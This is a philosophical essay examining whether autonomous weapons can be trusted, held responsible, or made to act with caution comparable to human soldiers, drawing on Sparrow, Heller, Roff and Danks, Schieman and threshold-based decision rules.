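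Even a robot that mattered morally might be less vulnerable than a soldier. To stop soldiers from growing too attached to their equipment, Wood suggests training handlers alongside a particular AI program and loading it into a combat vehicle shortly before deployment, so that losing the vehicle doesn't mean losing the program. If a robot of good character could survive losing its body this way, sending it would put less at risk than sending a person, though it might still suffer from what it did.

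### Whether civilians can judge a soldier's character

Lord first replies that Simpson holds robots to a standard that civilians can't check in soldiers. To know that a soldier has good character, the villager would have to see him act in many situations over a long time and understand why he acted as he did. This is especially difficult in an army, where a soldier has to follow rules, officers and comrades watch him, and he can be punished for misconduct. When he treats the villager well, she can't tell whether he does so out of decency or because of these pressures.

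In a 2013 paper, Simpson suggested two shortcuts. We can rely on the judgement of other people or of the institutions someone belongs to, and we can presume that a stranger is decent where most people are and a mistake wouldn't matter too much. Lord thinks neither helps much in a counter-insurgency. The villager would first need grounds for trusting the institution, and membership of NATO or a commitment to the Geneva Conventions is evidence of a soldier's trustworthiness only in some respects. Mistakes also matter a great deal when lives are at stake, and the soldiers may be foreigners whose values she doesn't share.

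Lord uses this last point to question what Simpson means by good character. If it means only having some stable values and acting sensibly on them, engineers can already program something close to it. If it means having the values that matter to Afghan villagers, many foreign soldiers may lack it too. Simpson could reply that there is a middle ground, because people who disagree about religion or loyalty still mostly agree that soldiers should not shoot children. I think this reply is fairly good, but Lord expects the disagreements to matter more than the agreement, because trust is easier to lose than to gain.

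Lord also doubts that civilians would always want soldiers of good character. A villager terrified of insurgents may want the patrol to shoot them on sight, while a conscientious soldier might hesitate and try to capture them. She might then think him too hesitant, even though he believed he was taking due care.

These points show that civilians can rarely verify a soldier's trustworthiness, but not that soldiers lack it or that robots have it. The man with the camera is better off facing a soldier who cares whether he lives, even if he cannot tell that the soldier cares. Lord's reply still succeeds against Simpson's narrower claim about rational trust, because if civilians lack good evidence about soldiers too, robots are at no special disadvantage.

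### Rules, roles and appearances

Even if civilians can't know soldiers' motives, they may have grounds to trust them. Lord argues that it can be rational to trust soldiers because the army will punish them if they misbehave. But fear of punishment makes a soldier reliable rather than trustworthy, as it does Nancy Potter's sexist employer. Lord's argument also doesn't apply to robots, because the threat of a court martial can't deter them. Engineers might make a robot follow the same rules without deterrence, and testing might show that it does, but then civilians would be relying on the test results.

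Lord's better argument, which draws on the philosopher Zac Cogley, is about roles: people can trust someone because their relationship entitles them to that person's consideration. Lord trusts a regular mechanic to fix the car because he is competent and has taken on the job, whatever his character, and would feel betrayed, not only inconvenienced, if the mechanic botched it. In the same way, a soldier who takes on guard duty might owe care to everyone who approaches, even if he is an unpleasant man who wants to go home.

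This is more than reliance, and it doesn't require distress. But a robot would have to be a party to the relationship, not just equipment. Lord admits that, for now, trusting robots on these grounds would arguably be little more than reliance, since we don't properly interact with them or usually feel betrayed when technology fails. Lord thinks more advanced robots could change this. If the checkpoint system noticed that the man was deaf and signed to him to stop, he might well feel betrayed if it then shot him. He would be right to feel that way only if the system could owe him something, and better interaction doesn't establish that it can.

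Lord also questions whether robots need motives, since motives can lead people astray. Fear and anger can't overwhelm a robot's judgement, and a sturdier body might let it immobilise an insurgent whom a soldier would have to kill. Better technology could make perverse results rarer. Machine-learning systems already work out many of their own rules from data, so they may respond correctly to a child chasing a ball. If all this happens, civilians will have good reasons to want the robots there, but these will still be reasons to rely on the robots rather than trust them.

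People also trust machines that have done nothing to deserve it. Lord recalls ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a therapist, mostly by turning users' sentences back on them. Its creator found his secretary confiding in it. Owners have also grown fond of robot vacuum cleaners, which neither look nor behave like people. From such cases Lord concludes that a robot may only need to appear to have the attributes of someone we trust. That might win civilians over, but a confidence trickster can do the same. Lord concedes that trusting a robot might be rational, given what civilians can know about secret military technology, and still be unwise.

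### Trusting the force as a whole

Soldiers don't choose their mission or most of their rules, so Lord suggests that civilians' trust may depend more on the force as a whole than on the individuals they meet. An army might also rely on aid agencies and information specialists to do much of the work of winning people over. Civilians could then trust the force normatively while trusting its robots only to behave predictably.

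Lord does preserve trustworthiness here, but as a property of the force rather than the robots. Someone who thinks machines can only be reliable could accept this, as Song does. It also makes civilians' position harder in Simpson's case, because Lord assumes that too few humans accompany the robots to build trusting relations with the population. The villager would have to judge people she has never met by how their machines behave and what their government promises.

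### What robots signal about the army that sends them

Simpson's second argument is that a villager who informs on insurgents should distrust the promises of an army that fights with robots. The villager needs the army to still be there next year, but robots are expendable, so a government that fights with them can enter and leave a war easily. Withdrawing from a province where 200 soldiers have died means admitting that they died for very little, whereas a government that has lost 200 machines has lost only money. Simpson saw a benefit in this distrust, because governments are more likely to treat war as a last resort if they still have to risk their soldiers' lives to fight it.

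The signalling argument depends on the absence of risk to soldiers' lives, not the absence of moral risk or psychological burden. A force of drones flown by pilots on another continent would send much the same signal, even though the pilots could feel guilt and stand trial. So the signalling argument could succeed even if the burden argument failed.

Lord replies that the signal depends on the circumstances. Casualties create pressure at home to withdraw, so an army that suffers none may be able to stay longer. If robots did some jobs better than soldiers, civilians might take a refusal to send them as a sign that the government didn't care. Lord cites a researcher who counted as many as 50 factors associated with trust, including past relations between the parties and familiarity with the technology. Simpson's and Lord's predictions about how civilians would react therefore both need evidence.

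I think Lord is right that robots make it easier for an army to stay, but they also make it easier to leave. The villager wants to know whether the government would keep its promise if doing so became hard, and she can't learn that from a presence that is easy to maintain. She could learn it from other things, such as a treaty or a long record of keeping promises. Lord also points out that robots would send no special signal if civilians couldn't distinguish them from human soldiers. That is true, but an army that depended on this would be deceiving the people whose trust it wanted.

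Heather Roff, who studies robots in war, recalls in the Carnegie Council's *AI, Military Ethics, & Being Alchemists of Meaning* that she once wondered why states reluctant to risk soldiers in humanitarian interventions didn't send robots instead. She came to think the argument was terrible, because those states would be telling the people in danger that "you’re not really worth human lives". Her objection is about respect more than staying power, and it seems strongest when robots are a poor substitute for soldiers. If a fire brigade sends a robot into a burning house because it can carry people out faster than a firefighter can, the family has little reason to feel insulted.

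In 2016, Simpson and Vincent Müller defended autonomous weapons on other grounds, arguing that using them could be permissible if they exposed non-combatants to less risk than human armies do and kept that risk as low as technology allows. This is compatible with Simpson's earlier paper, which was about whether robots could win a particular kind of war. But Simpson and Müller also expect people's horror of robots to fade with familiarity, as shoppers' reluctance to use self-checkout machines did. If they are right, civilians' present feelings are weak evidence about how they would respond to robots in 30 years. Still, losing their horror of robots would not by itself give civilians a reason to trust them. Simpson and Müller also list the danger that such weapons make war too easy among the objections they have not answered.

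### What soldiers need to know about a comrade

Soldiers who work beside an autonomous weapon have more evidence about it than villagers do, but they may depend on it for their lives. In their presentation *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks distinguish two kinds of trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do, based on its predictable behaviour in familiar conditions, and it is all the trust soldiers need to have in a rifle or a truck. Soldiers need thick trust in each other, which means knowing why someone will act, because battlefields change quickly and no training can cover every situation.

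Suppose a woman carrying a bundle runs towards the checkpoint, chased by armed men, and nobody has trained for anything like it. A soldier has never seen his comrade in this situation, but if he knows that she is cautious and hates risking civilians' lives, he can guess that she will watch the men and not fire at the woman. If all he knows about the automated gun is that it passed its tests, he can't tell which features of the scene it will respond to. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing what it will classify as hostile. He says it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing in a new situation without understanding what it prioritises.

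Enemies will also create new situations deliberately. Danks mentions that an attacker can make a self-driving car's vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit by putting a few pieces of tape on the sign, without touching the car's software. A gun's excellent record in ordinary conditions would be little evidence of how it performs against people who have studied how to fool it.

Roff and Danks (2018) conclude in *Trust but Verify* that, under the training and procurement practices of the time, warfighters had no way to come to trust autonomous weapons that can recognise changes in context and plan beyond the immediate task. Such a weapon may do something new even in a familiar setting, which undermines thin trust. It also lacks the human beliefs and desires that would let soldiers work out its reasons, which undermines thick trust. So, paradoxically, the more autonomous the weapon is,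 the less soldiers can trust it, at least in the near future.

Thick trust is still less demanding than it sounds. A soldier can understand why an enemy sniper acts and predict him well without finding him trustworthy. If engineers could show that the checkpoint gun consistently gives heavy weight to sparing civilians, soldiers might know enough about its priorities to predict what it would do in new situations, whether or not it could feel guilty. Roff and Danks show why a good test record isn't enough, but they don't show that a weapon has to be able to suffer. Their argument is about understanding a machine's values, which is partly an engineering problem.

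They propose three changes, which armies could combine. A specialist soldier could handle the weapon, much as others handle military dogs. The whole unit could train with it in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armies could also change how they develop and buy such weapons so that everyone understands what the weapons are for. Official guidance has since moved in a similar direction. The training card *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, produced for British defence teams, notes that rules published in November 2024 require qualified staff, understandable systems and continued assessment after deployment.

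Wood, who develops the idea of handlers furthest, thinks familiarity matters more than a technical explanation. Pilots and tank commanders often sense that something is wrong with their machine before they can say what. He proposes that handlers take part in an AI system's training and try to trick or break it, so that they learn how it fails. He also points out that we trust other people even though their minds are opaque to us.

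That comparison helps only up to a point. We can guess at other people's reasons because we have similar fears and attachments, but an AI system may fail because of corrupted data or enemy jamming, and one fault can spread through a network of weapons. Wood himself says that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but don't always predict them better. He also warns that a handler who knows a system well will know not to be sure of it in a new environment. Familiarity therefore gives soldiers well-founded thin trust and a sense of its limits, but it doesn't obviously give them the thick trust that Roff and Danks think new situations require.

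Soldiers can also feel affection for a machine that has done nothing to earn it. Wood cites a 2009 report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. If soldiers risk their lives for machines that armies bought to protect them, the reduced risk to soldiers that Simpson worried about disappears, even though the machines have no moral status.

The man with the camera can't train with the gun or learn how it behaves. He has to depend on the soldiers to know when it is likely to fail and to care enough about him to switch it off.

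## Whether a decision to kill must weigh on the one who makes it

Several critics of autonomous weapons think that killing a person ought to weigh on whoever does it, even if this doesn't change who dies. They would therefore object even to a gun that never failed. Nobody would need to care about the people in front of such a gun if caring mattered only because it led soldiers to switch off faulty ones.

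### Doing justice to the decision

In a 2016 essay that Heller quotes, Heyns called a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality". He wanted a human being to "decide afresh" each time whether to use force, because killing would otherwise become mechanical. He did not claim that the human would choose better. His 2013 report had accepted that states might be obliged to use robots if the robots followed the laws of war better than people do.

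Heyns asks for a fresh decision but does not say what making it should feel like. A soldier who looks at the man with the camera, thinks for two seconds and coldly fires has still made one. Rosert and Sauer also want the killing to burden someone's psyche. In 2019 they accused an army that kills without this burden of "outsourc[ing] moral costs" that it ought to bear. Riesen, by contrast, wants to spare soldiers the distress.

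Heller groups them with Linda Eggert, who seems to be making a different point. The law sometimes permits soldiers to do what is morally wrong because doing right in war can be so hard. Eggert observes that machines don't struggle in this way, so the same leniency isn't justified for them. Her argument supports stricter rules for machines, but it doesn't require anyone to suffer.

Heyns, Rosert and Sauer still need to explain what the weight adds if the same people die either way.

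### Regret without blame

Bernard Williams's idea of agent-regret offers one explanation. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders are sorry too, but the driver's regret is different because he did it. His friends will rightly tell him that he was not to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and drove on.

Suppose a soldier checked everything she could and still shot the deaf man. An inquiry may clear her. But if she feels no more than someone who read about the death in a newspaper, something seems wrong with how she regards him, though not with how she did her job. The regret we expect of her does not depend on her having made a mistake, so engineers could not make it unnecessary by eliminating careless strikes. This is probably the best reason to think that even a very accurate gun would lack something.

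But the regret comes after the shot, so it can't have made the decision any better. If the soldier had died a minute after firing, before she felt any regret, her decision would have been no worse. Her attitude when she fired must be what matters, and the regret is a sign of it.

Williams's driver kills by accident, while a soldier who shoots a real bomber means to do it and may be right to. Skerker and colleagues apply the term "agent-regret" to the soldier too. They describe someone who may need a quiet moment after killing, or may later talk about it "with sobriety and agent-regret". This use is plausible, but it extends the term beyond harm that someone causes by bad luck.

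### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a machine cannot act for the right reasons when it decides to kill. In the just war tradition, Augustine thought that soldiers had to act for the right reasons, and Aquinas quoted him with approval. On the most widely held accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. If the checkpoint gun has no beliefs or desires, it may refrain from shooting the man, but not for the reason that his life matters.

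*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument made by Purves and his co-authors. According to the paper, they also held that nobody can turn moral reasoning into a set of rules. That claim is about how well machines could decide, whereas the claim about reasons would apply even to a machine that always decided correctly.

Skerker and colleagues, who include Purves and Jenkins, later admitted that a concern for motives favours machines if most soldiers kill from evil motives, because a machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act out of hatred or revenge either. The 2015 paper had already allowed that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override its objection.

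This argument also supports the need for psychological burden less than it first appears to. A soldier can hold fire because the man's life matters to her and still feel calm.

### What soldiers concede to one another

Skerker and colleagues then offer an objection that does not depend on soldiers having good motives. It rests on the permission to kill that soldiers on opposing sides give each other. They derive this permission from the more general idea that people give up certain rights so that officials of just institutions can do their jobs. For example, a police officer who follows the rules does not wrong a foreign tourist by ordering her to stop.

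Since a machine cannot bear duties in return, soldiers have given it no such permission, and an officer cannot transfer hers to it. Skerker and colleagues compare her to an accountant, who may read a client's papers but not send them to another firm, and to an executive, who cannot hand a negotiation to her seven-year-old daughter. They conclude that everyone an autonomous weapon targets is an illegitimate target, however well the weapon chooses.

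Permission to kill depends on the capacity to suffer over a killing, so someone who kills from a distance can still hold it. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he holds this permission because he can grapple with what he is doing and knows that an enemy could do the same to him and his fellow citizens.

One difficulty is that some soldiers lack the capacity. Skerker and colleagues accept that an army of sadistic killers, like an army of trained dogs or children, would wrong its enemies. This is consistent with their argument, but most armies probably contain a few sadistic killers. If two men in the same trench die from the same volley, one may have suffered a wrong that the other did not because his killer lacked the capacity, which neither victim could have known.

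The argument also suits the battlefield better than the checkpoint. It covers uniformed soldiers, and irregular fighters who wear uniforms and carry their weapons openly. A man with a bomb under his coat is not part of this arrangement, and soldiers may shoot him because of what he is about to do. The man with the camera has not given anyone permission to aim at him. Skerker and colleagues do extend their argument to civilians. They say civilians accept the risk of unintended deaths only from attackers who can weigh those deaths with proper reluctance. But they mean civilians killed in an attack on something else, not someone a guard mistakes for the target.

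Skerker and colleagues' objection also applies only to a weapon that targets people itself but cannot bear duties. If the weapon is only a tool, the officer does the targeting, and they grant that their objection does not apply to unsophisticated weapons. If it fully understands what it is doing, soldiers could give it permission to target them. Michael Robillard argues that even advanced weapons make no decisions of their own, because they follow conditional orders from their designers. Skerker and colleagues answer that soldiers have no reciprocal arrangement with designers. If they had one, an enemy could legitimately kill a retired engineer for work she did on an aircraft 30 years earlier. This answer shows that designers are the wrong people to hold the permission, but it doesn't rule out the officer who switches the weapon on.

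Skerker and colleagues say they want to explain why many people find killing by machine grotesque. They do not argue that this objection outweighs every benefit, and one of them doesn't share the feeling that death by robot is worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.

### Heller's replies about suffering and risk

In one of his three main replies to Rosert and Sauer, Heller doubts that soldiers in a firefight have time for such thoughts. He grants that they may feel the weight afterwards, but says that many people who kill from a distance do not. One drone pilot told the writer Peter Singer that the work was like a video game. Studies of soldiers' distress bear on how common this detachment is, but states keep using drones whether or not the pilots feel anything.

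These points count against the view that a killing is acceptable only if it distresses the killer. They count much less against Skerker and colleagues, because a drone pilot who feels nothing at the time may still be able to understand what he did and may feel it years later, which the gun never will.

Heller's comparison with weapons already in use is harder to dismiss. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet don't know whom they are killing, and neither do soldiers who fire into an area to stop anyone crossing it. *Robots and Respect* (2016) makes the same reply to Sparrow's claim that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy, arguing that the supposed difference from accepted weapons is illusory. A critic who answers that bombing from that height is also wrong is objecting to much of modern warfare, and few people who want to ban autonomous weapons also want to ban artillery.

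Heller's remaining reply is that the officer who switches on the checkpoint gun can bear the burden. He admits that she may not react as a soldier in close combat would, but calls this a difference of degree and suggests that responsibility for such a powerful weapon might even be a special burden. Sparrow similarly suggested in 2012 that the right place to look for the required attitude might be in the person who orders the deployment.

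This seems right but incomplete, because what she regrets depends on what she knows. If she commands 40 such guns and receives a monthly total of deaths, she may regret the policy without regretting the death of the man with the camera. An army could reduce this problem by making her review the recording of every death. Heller doesn't require that, and his reply would be stronger if he did.

A separate objection is that machines let one side attack without putting its soldiers in danger. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn hold that honour in war requires people to risk sacrifice, and nobody does so if no human takes part in the attack. Ozlem Ulgen argues that replacing a soldier with a machine places the soldier's dignity above the target's. Heller replies that, by this reasoning, snipers, bomber crews and drone pilots also act unethically. He also sees nothing selfish in protecting soldiers,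 many of whom did not choose to fight. The US Defense Department's law of war manual ties honour to accepting limits on how one fights, and a soldier can accept those limits without being ready to die.

### The exchange with Schwarz and Renic

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, partly agree with Heller on whether a killer must risk his own life. They say few if any opponents of autonomous weapons think so. Heller found some writers who come close to this view, but neither side now relies on it.

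Critics of delegating the decision to kill to machines argue that only a human decision-maker can experience the weight of killing. They worry that a machine is taking over a role that used to depend on human judgement, a concern that doesn't assume machines decide as people do. They also ask whether programming a system in advance, when nobody can know exactly what it will do, is the same as deciding to kill in the moment.

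Schwarz and Renic also reject Heller's military precedents. One is CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that released a torpedo when it recognised the sound of a Soviet submarine. The weapons that worry Schwarz and Renic would use AI to identify targets by much broader criteria and with much more autonomy. Another is "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place where they suspect the enemy is hiding, to make him move or shoot back. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers can't see whom they might hit but still understand what a human target is and what killing one means.

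The officer who switches on the gun understands that too, so understanding alone doesn't distinguish her from soldiers firing into a line of trees. A better distinction is that the soldiers can stop when a child runs out, while the officer who switched on the gun on Monday isn't there to stop it on Thursday.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller's answer is mostly about consequences. He complains that Schwarz and Renic never explain why letting machines kill without any idea of the value of life would make war more violent. He suspects that they are relying on compassion, because only a human can choose not to kill. He thinks that sparing people whom soldiers may lawfully kill is more likely to make war less humane than more humane. He adds that his own prediction about machines is falsifiable, unlike his critics' faith in humans.

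Heller is right that Schwarz and Renic mix two kinds of objection. In much of their paper, they argue that the technology is unreliable, a problem that better technology could fix. They do not say whether they would accept a weapon that killed fewer civilians. But his complaint about falsifiability does not undermine the claim about moral weight. No experiment could refute the view that torture is wrong even when it works, and this is not a defect. An experiment could not establish Heller's own assumption that weapons should be judged by the suffering they cause, either.

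He also does not answer their question about timing. He quotes it, but instead asks how a human decision in the moment would restrain violence. He does not return to his earlier suggestion that the person who deploys a weapon can carry the burden, although it was his most promising reply.

Schwarz and Renic never say how heavily a decision to kill must weigh on the person who makes it. They describe the American targeting programme Project Maven, in which a person may approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. If that person feels the weight of each killing in the way they require, the requirement is very easy to meet. If not, it rules out much of the killing that humans already approve.

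### Whether anyone is to blame

The burden argument is also about moral risk, and the best-known objection on this point is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has made no mistake about the facts, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

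Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible when the machine kills, and rejects all three. He thinks it would be unfair to blame anyone else if the machine acted on ends of its own, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Yet a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, Sparrow writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin". Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, and if investigators can't identify culprits, the threat of prosecution won't restrain anyone. He finds a similar fault in anti-personnel mines, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill.

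Skerker and colleagues report an objection two of them had made earlier, that if a weapon never committed a crime, it is puzzling why it should matter that nobody could be held responsible for one. This doesn't fully answer Sparrow, who thinks someone should accept responsibility for lawful killings as well.

A more serious problem is that Sparrow's machine must be independent enough to break the link between the officer and the killing, but not so independent that it is itself responsible. He says that even very advanced AI would probably fall into this "grey area". But in 2016 he accepted that we might equally well see the robot as a tool an officer uses to try to kill someone, whoever that turns out to be. This description seems more natural for a gun that fires at people who match a pattern.

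### Accepting blame in advance

Other philosophers accept Sparrow's demand and try to meet it. Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard developed a similar idea, the "moral gambit", in 2022. The people who design, develop and deploy a weapon would know that it might behave unpredictably, and would willingly accept moral responsibility even for what they could not foresee.

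*A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) sets out the conditions that Taddeo and Blanchard attach to the gambit. Responsibility has to fall on individuals, not on the organisation. The people who accept it need systems they can interpret and enough knowledge to judge the risks, and the military has to audit its decisions and provide remedies when things go wrong. Taddeo and Blanchard also limit the gambit to non-lethal weapons, since otherwise people would be gambling with the lives of others, so on their own terms it could not justify the checkpoint gun.

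Suppose an army extended the idea anyway, and the officer signed a statement accepting responsibility for every death. If it was reckless to put the gun beside a busy road, she is to blame whether or not she signed. If she took every reasonable precaution and the gun did something nobody could have foreseen, her signature may oblige her to explain herself to the family, or to resign, but it is hard to see how it could make her guilty. She would be in much the same position as Williams's lorry driver, except that she agreed beforehand to answer for the accident. Her agreement would still help the relatives, because they would at least know whom to ask for an explanation.

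Chomanski doubts that armies would make even this much happen. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other people, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake, but in December announced it would punish nobody. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which found that American military justice relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts. Commanders decided whether a case went to trial, even though an investigation might call their own conduct into question. If people who accept the gambit expect similar leniency, they have little reason to be careful.

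He admits that an officer may hold herself responsible even if her superiors do not, and that outsiders may blame her. His evidence also counts against some critics of autonomous weapons, because people made the decisions that led to the Kabul strike and none of them were punished. In principle a soldier runs a moral risk that a machine does not, but in practice an army can leave the soldier with very little to answer for.

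Chomanski's other worry is that accountability might make the officer too cautious. He compares the officer to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, who get the blame if they approve a dangerous drug but rarely if they delay a good one. In the early 1980s, Henry Miller's team there was ready to recommend approving a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

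The military equivalent is excessive hesitation. Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica while United Nations peacekeepers were stationed nearby. The peacekeepers' mandate allowed lethal force only in self-defence, so Chomanski does not attribute their inaction to fear of blame. But the United Nations later allowed most of its missions to use force to protect civilians, and they have rarely done so. The lawyers Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver wrote 20 years after the massacre that peacekeepers "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction".

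This shows that blame can make people too cautious, but the effect depends largely on what an army blames them for. An army could investigate an officer's failure to act as seriously as her decision to act. An officer who refuses to switch on the checkpoint gun also doesn't leave the road unguarded, because soldiers can guard it instead. Her caution leads to more deaths only if the gun would have done better than the soldiers.

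### The soldier's share

Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that autonomous weapons leave no gap in responsibility. Sparrow assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, on ends of its own, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman replies that no soldier has ever acted autonomously by that standard, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and share responsibility with those who send them. He regards an autonomous weapon as a sophisticated tool and holds the commanders who delegate tasks to it responsible for the results.

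Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with several accomplices, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Before the murders, Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a screening form he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". Schieman doesn't excuse Green, but he thinks the officers who kept him on duty were also to blame, because they should have seen that he couldn't tell whom it was permissible to kill. He argues that a capable weapon with no moral sense puts its commander in a similar position.

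The law already judges commanders in this way. The Yamashita standard holds them responsible for what they should have known. It is named after a general whom the victors executed after the Second World War for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. Schieman concludes that commanders should use a weapon only where and when they can reasonably expect it to do no wrong. The US Navy's Aegis system can shoot down aircraft and missiles by itself, but the navy generally reserves that mode for last-ditch defence. Schieman would blame a commander for a machine's behaviour even if Sparrow is right that this is unfair.

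A gun that has passed every test may fail without any of the many warnings that Green gave his officers. A commander who had no reason to expect the failure would not seem to be at fault under the Yamashita standard. Schieman's best answer is that an officer who knows a weapon can be unpredictable has already been warned, and is negligent if she puts it where civilians walk. That answer probably covers most accidents at a checkpoint, but not all of them.

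It is less clear what happens to the soldier's own share of the blame. Schieman says that Green's guilt and his superiors' guilt were more or less independent, and that the superiors would have been negligent even if Green had killed nobody. If so, removing the soldier does not pass his share of the blame to the officer. She is responsible for putting the gun there, but no person looked at the man with the camera and shot him without due care, so nobody is to blame for doing that.

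A commander's responsibility also doesn't guarantee that she will feel its weight. Schieman retells Robert McNamara's story about General Curtis LeMay, who ordered the firebombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War. When a pilot grieved for a wingman who had died on a low-level raid, LeMay said that it hurt him just as much, because "I sent him there!" Then he reminded the pilot that they had lost one wingman and destroyed Tokyo. McNamara, who helped plan the campaign, later said that he and LeMay had behaved as war criminals. LeMay bore the moral risk for everyone who died under the bombs, but in McNamara's story he was weighed down by the wingman's death.

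## Building caution into a machine that has nothing to lose

The third premise of the burden argument is that machines cannot respond to moral risk or psychological burden. Nobody thinks an automated gun at a checkpoint dreads shooting the wrong man. But if dread matters only because it makes soldiers check their target again before firing, engineers may be able to build a gun that does the same check without feeling dread. The gun would then be responding to moral risk functionally, through its behavior alone.

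### Deriving the threshold

Heller's sample targeting rule was to fire when the probability of a match exceeds 95%. An engineer can derive a number like this from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the approaching man is a lawful target, Cw the cost of a wrongful strike, and Cm the cost of wrongly holding fire. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × Cm. Firing has the lower expected cost only if (1 − p) × Cw is less than p × Cm, which rearranges to:

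p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the confidence threshold for striking is 19/20, or 95%. A threshold of 99% treats a wrongful strike as 99 times as bad. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites Chow (1970) for the general form of this rule.

The same reasoning covers bystanders. Suppose a shot would also endanger people standing behind the man, with expected harm B to them. Firing does this harm whether or not he is an attacker, so the threshold rises to (Cw + B) / (Cw + Cm). If Cw is 19 and Cm is 1, a B of 0.5 raises the threshold to 97.5%. A B of 1 raises it to 100%, and the gun never fires. This is a rough version of proportionality, which rules out shooting even a known attacker if the shot would do bystanders as much harm as he would do.

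Deciding how bad each kind of mistake is requires a moral judgement. Suppose a bomber would kill ten people at the barrier and a wrongful shot would kill one. If the army counts every death equally, which is the most obvious approach, the gun fires at anyone with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being a bomber. Near that threshold, about ten of every eleven people it shot would be innocent. To get the threshold back to 95%, the army has to treat killing an innocent person as 190 times as bad as each death it fails to prevent. Many people think killing is much worse than failing to save, but hardly anyone could say whether 190 is the right number.

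*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* argues that a robot can hold fire by default whenever it is unsure, but concedes that another military could make firing the default. The formula works equally well for both, so somebody has to choose the number that sets how certain the robot must be before it fires, and the people it might shoot have no say in that choice. The formula's one advantage over a soldier's private judgement is that investigators can read the number afterwards and ask who approved it.

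### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule also depends on p being accurate. Suppose the software gives each of 100 people a 97% probability of being an attacker, but only 80 are. The gun fires at all of them and wrongly kills 20, for a total harm of 20 × 19 = 380. Never firing would have led to a total harm of 80, so the rule meant to make the gun cautious has made it nearly five times as harmful as a gun that never fires.

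Language models, the programs behind chatbots, show how large this problem can be. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave ten models very hard academic questions and asked how confident they were in their answers. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. The researchers then replaced the model's own choices about when to answer with the threshold rule, applied to its stated confidence. On a scale where never answering scores zero, its average score under heavy penalties rose from −0.85 to −0.17. All ten models improved in this way, but they would still have scored higher by never answering.

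Engineers can correct overconfidence by comparing a system's stated probabilities with its record, but the correction may not work in other settings. Moon corrected models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the correction to another set. At a threshold of 75%, this worked less well than telling the models they could abstain. An army that tests its gun in one town and uses it in another has the same problem, and it also faces attackers who try to look harmless.

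### Waiting and asking

Instead of firing or holding fire, a system can abstain, either by declining to decide or by referring the case to a person. Suppose that asking a guard carries a penalty of 0.2 on the scale above, because of the delay, and that the guard always answers correctly. The best policy is then to hold fire when p is below 20%, fire when p is above about 98.9%, and ask the guard in between.

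If the penalty for delay is above 0.95, asking is never worthwhile, and the gun goes back to the 95% rule. The penalty may well be that high when the man is only a few seconds away. Abstaining without asking anyone doesn't solve the problem either. A chatbot that says "I don't know" usually leaves things as they were, but a gun that abstains holds its fire, and people die if the man has a bomb. The guard's answer is also less useful if he simply goes along with the software, as Hatherley thinks doctors should when a diagnostic program is better than they are.

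Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, deny that machines can hesitate at all. They accept that a machine can run several checks before it acts, but say it cannot "pause for ethical reflection". If they mean that a gun can't reconsider whether it should be shooting people, they are probably right about most guns. But engineers can build a gun that waits long enough to identify what a person is holding, which is mainly what the man with the camera needs.

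The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might even be better than soldiers at waiting before they shoot. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it doesn't need to fire when it is unsure of a target. Arkin expects patience from a robot because it has nothing to lose, which is the burden argument's reason for distrusting it.

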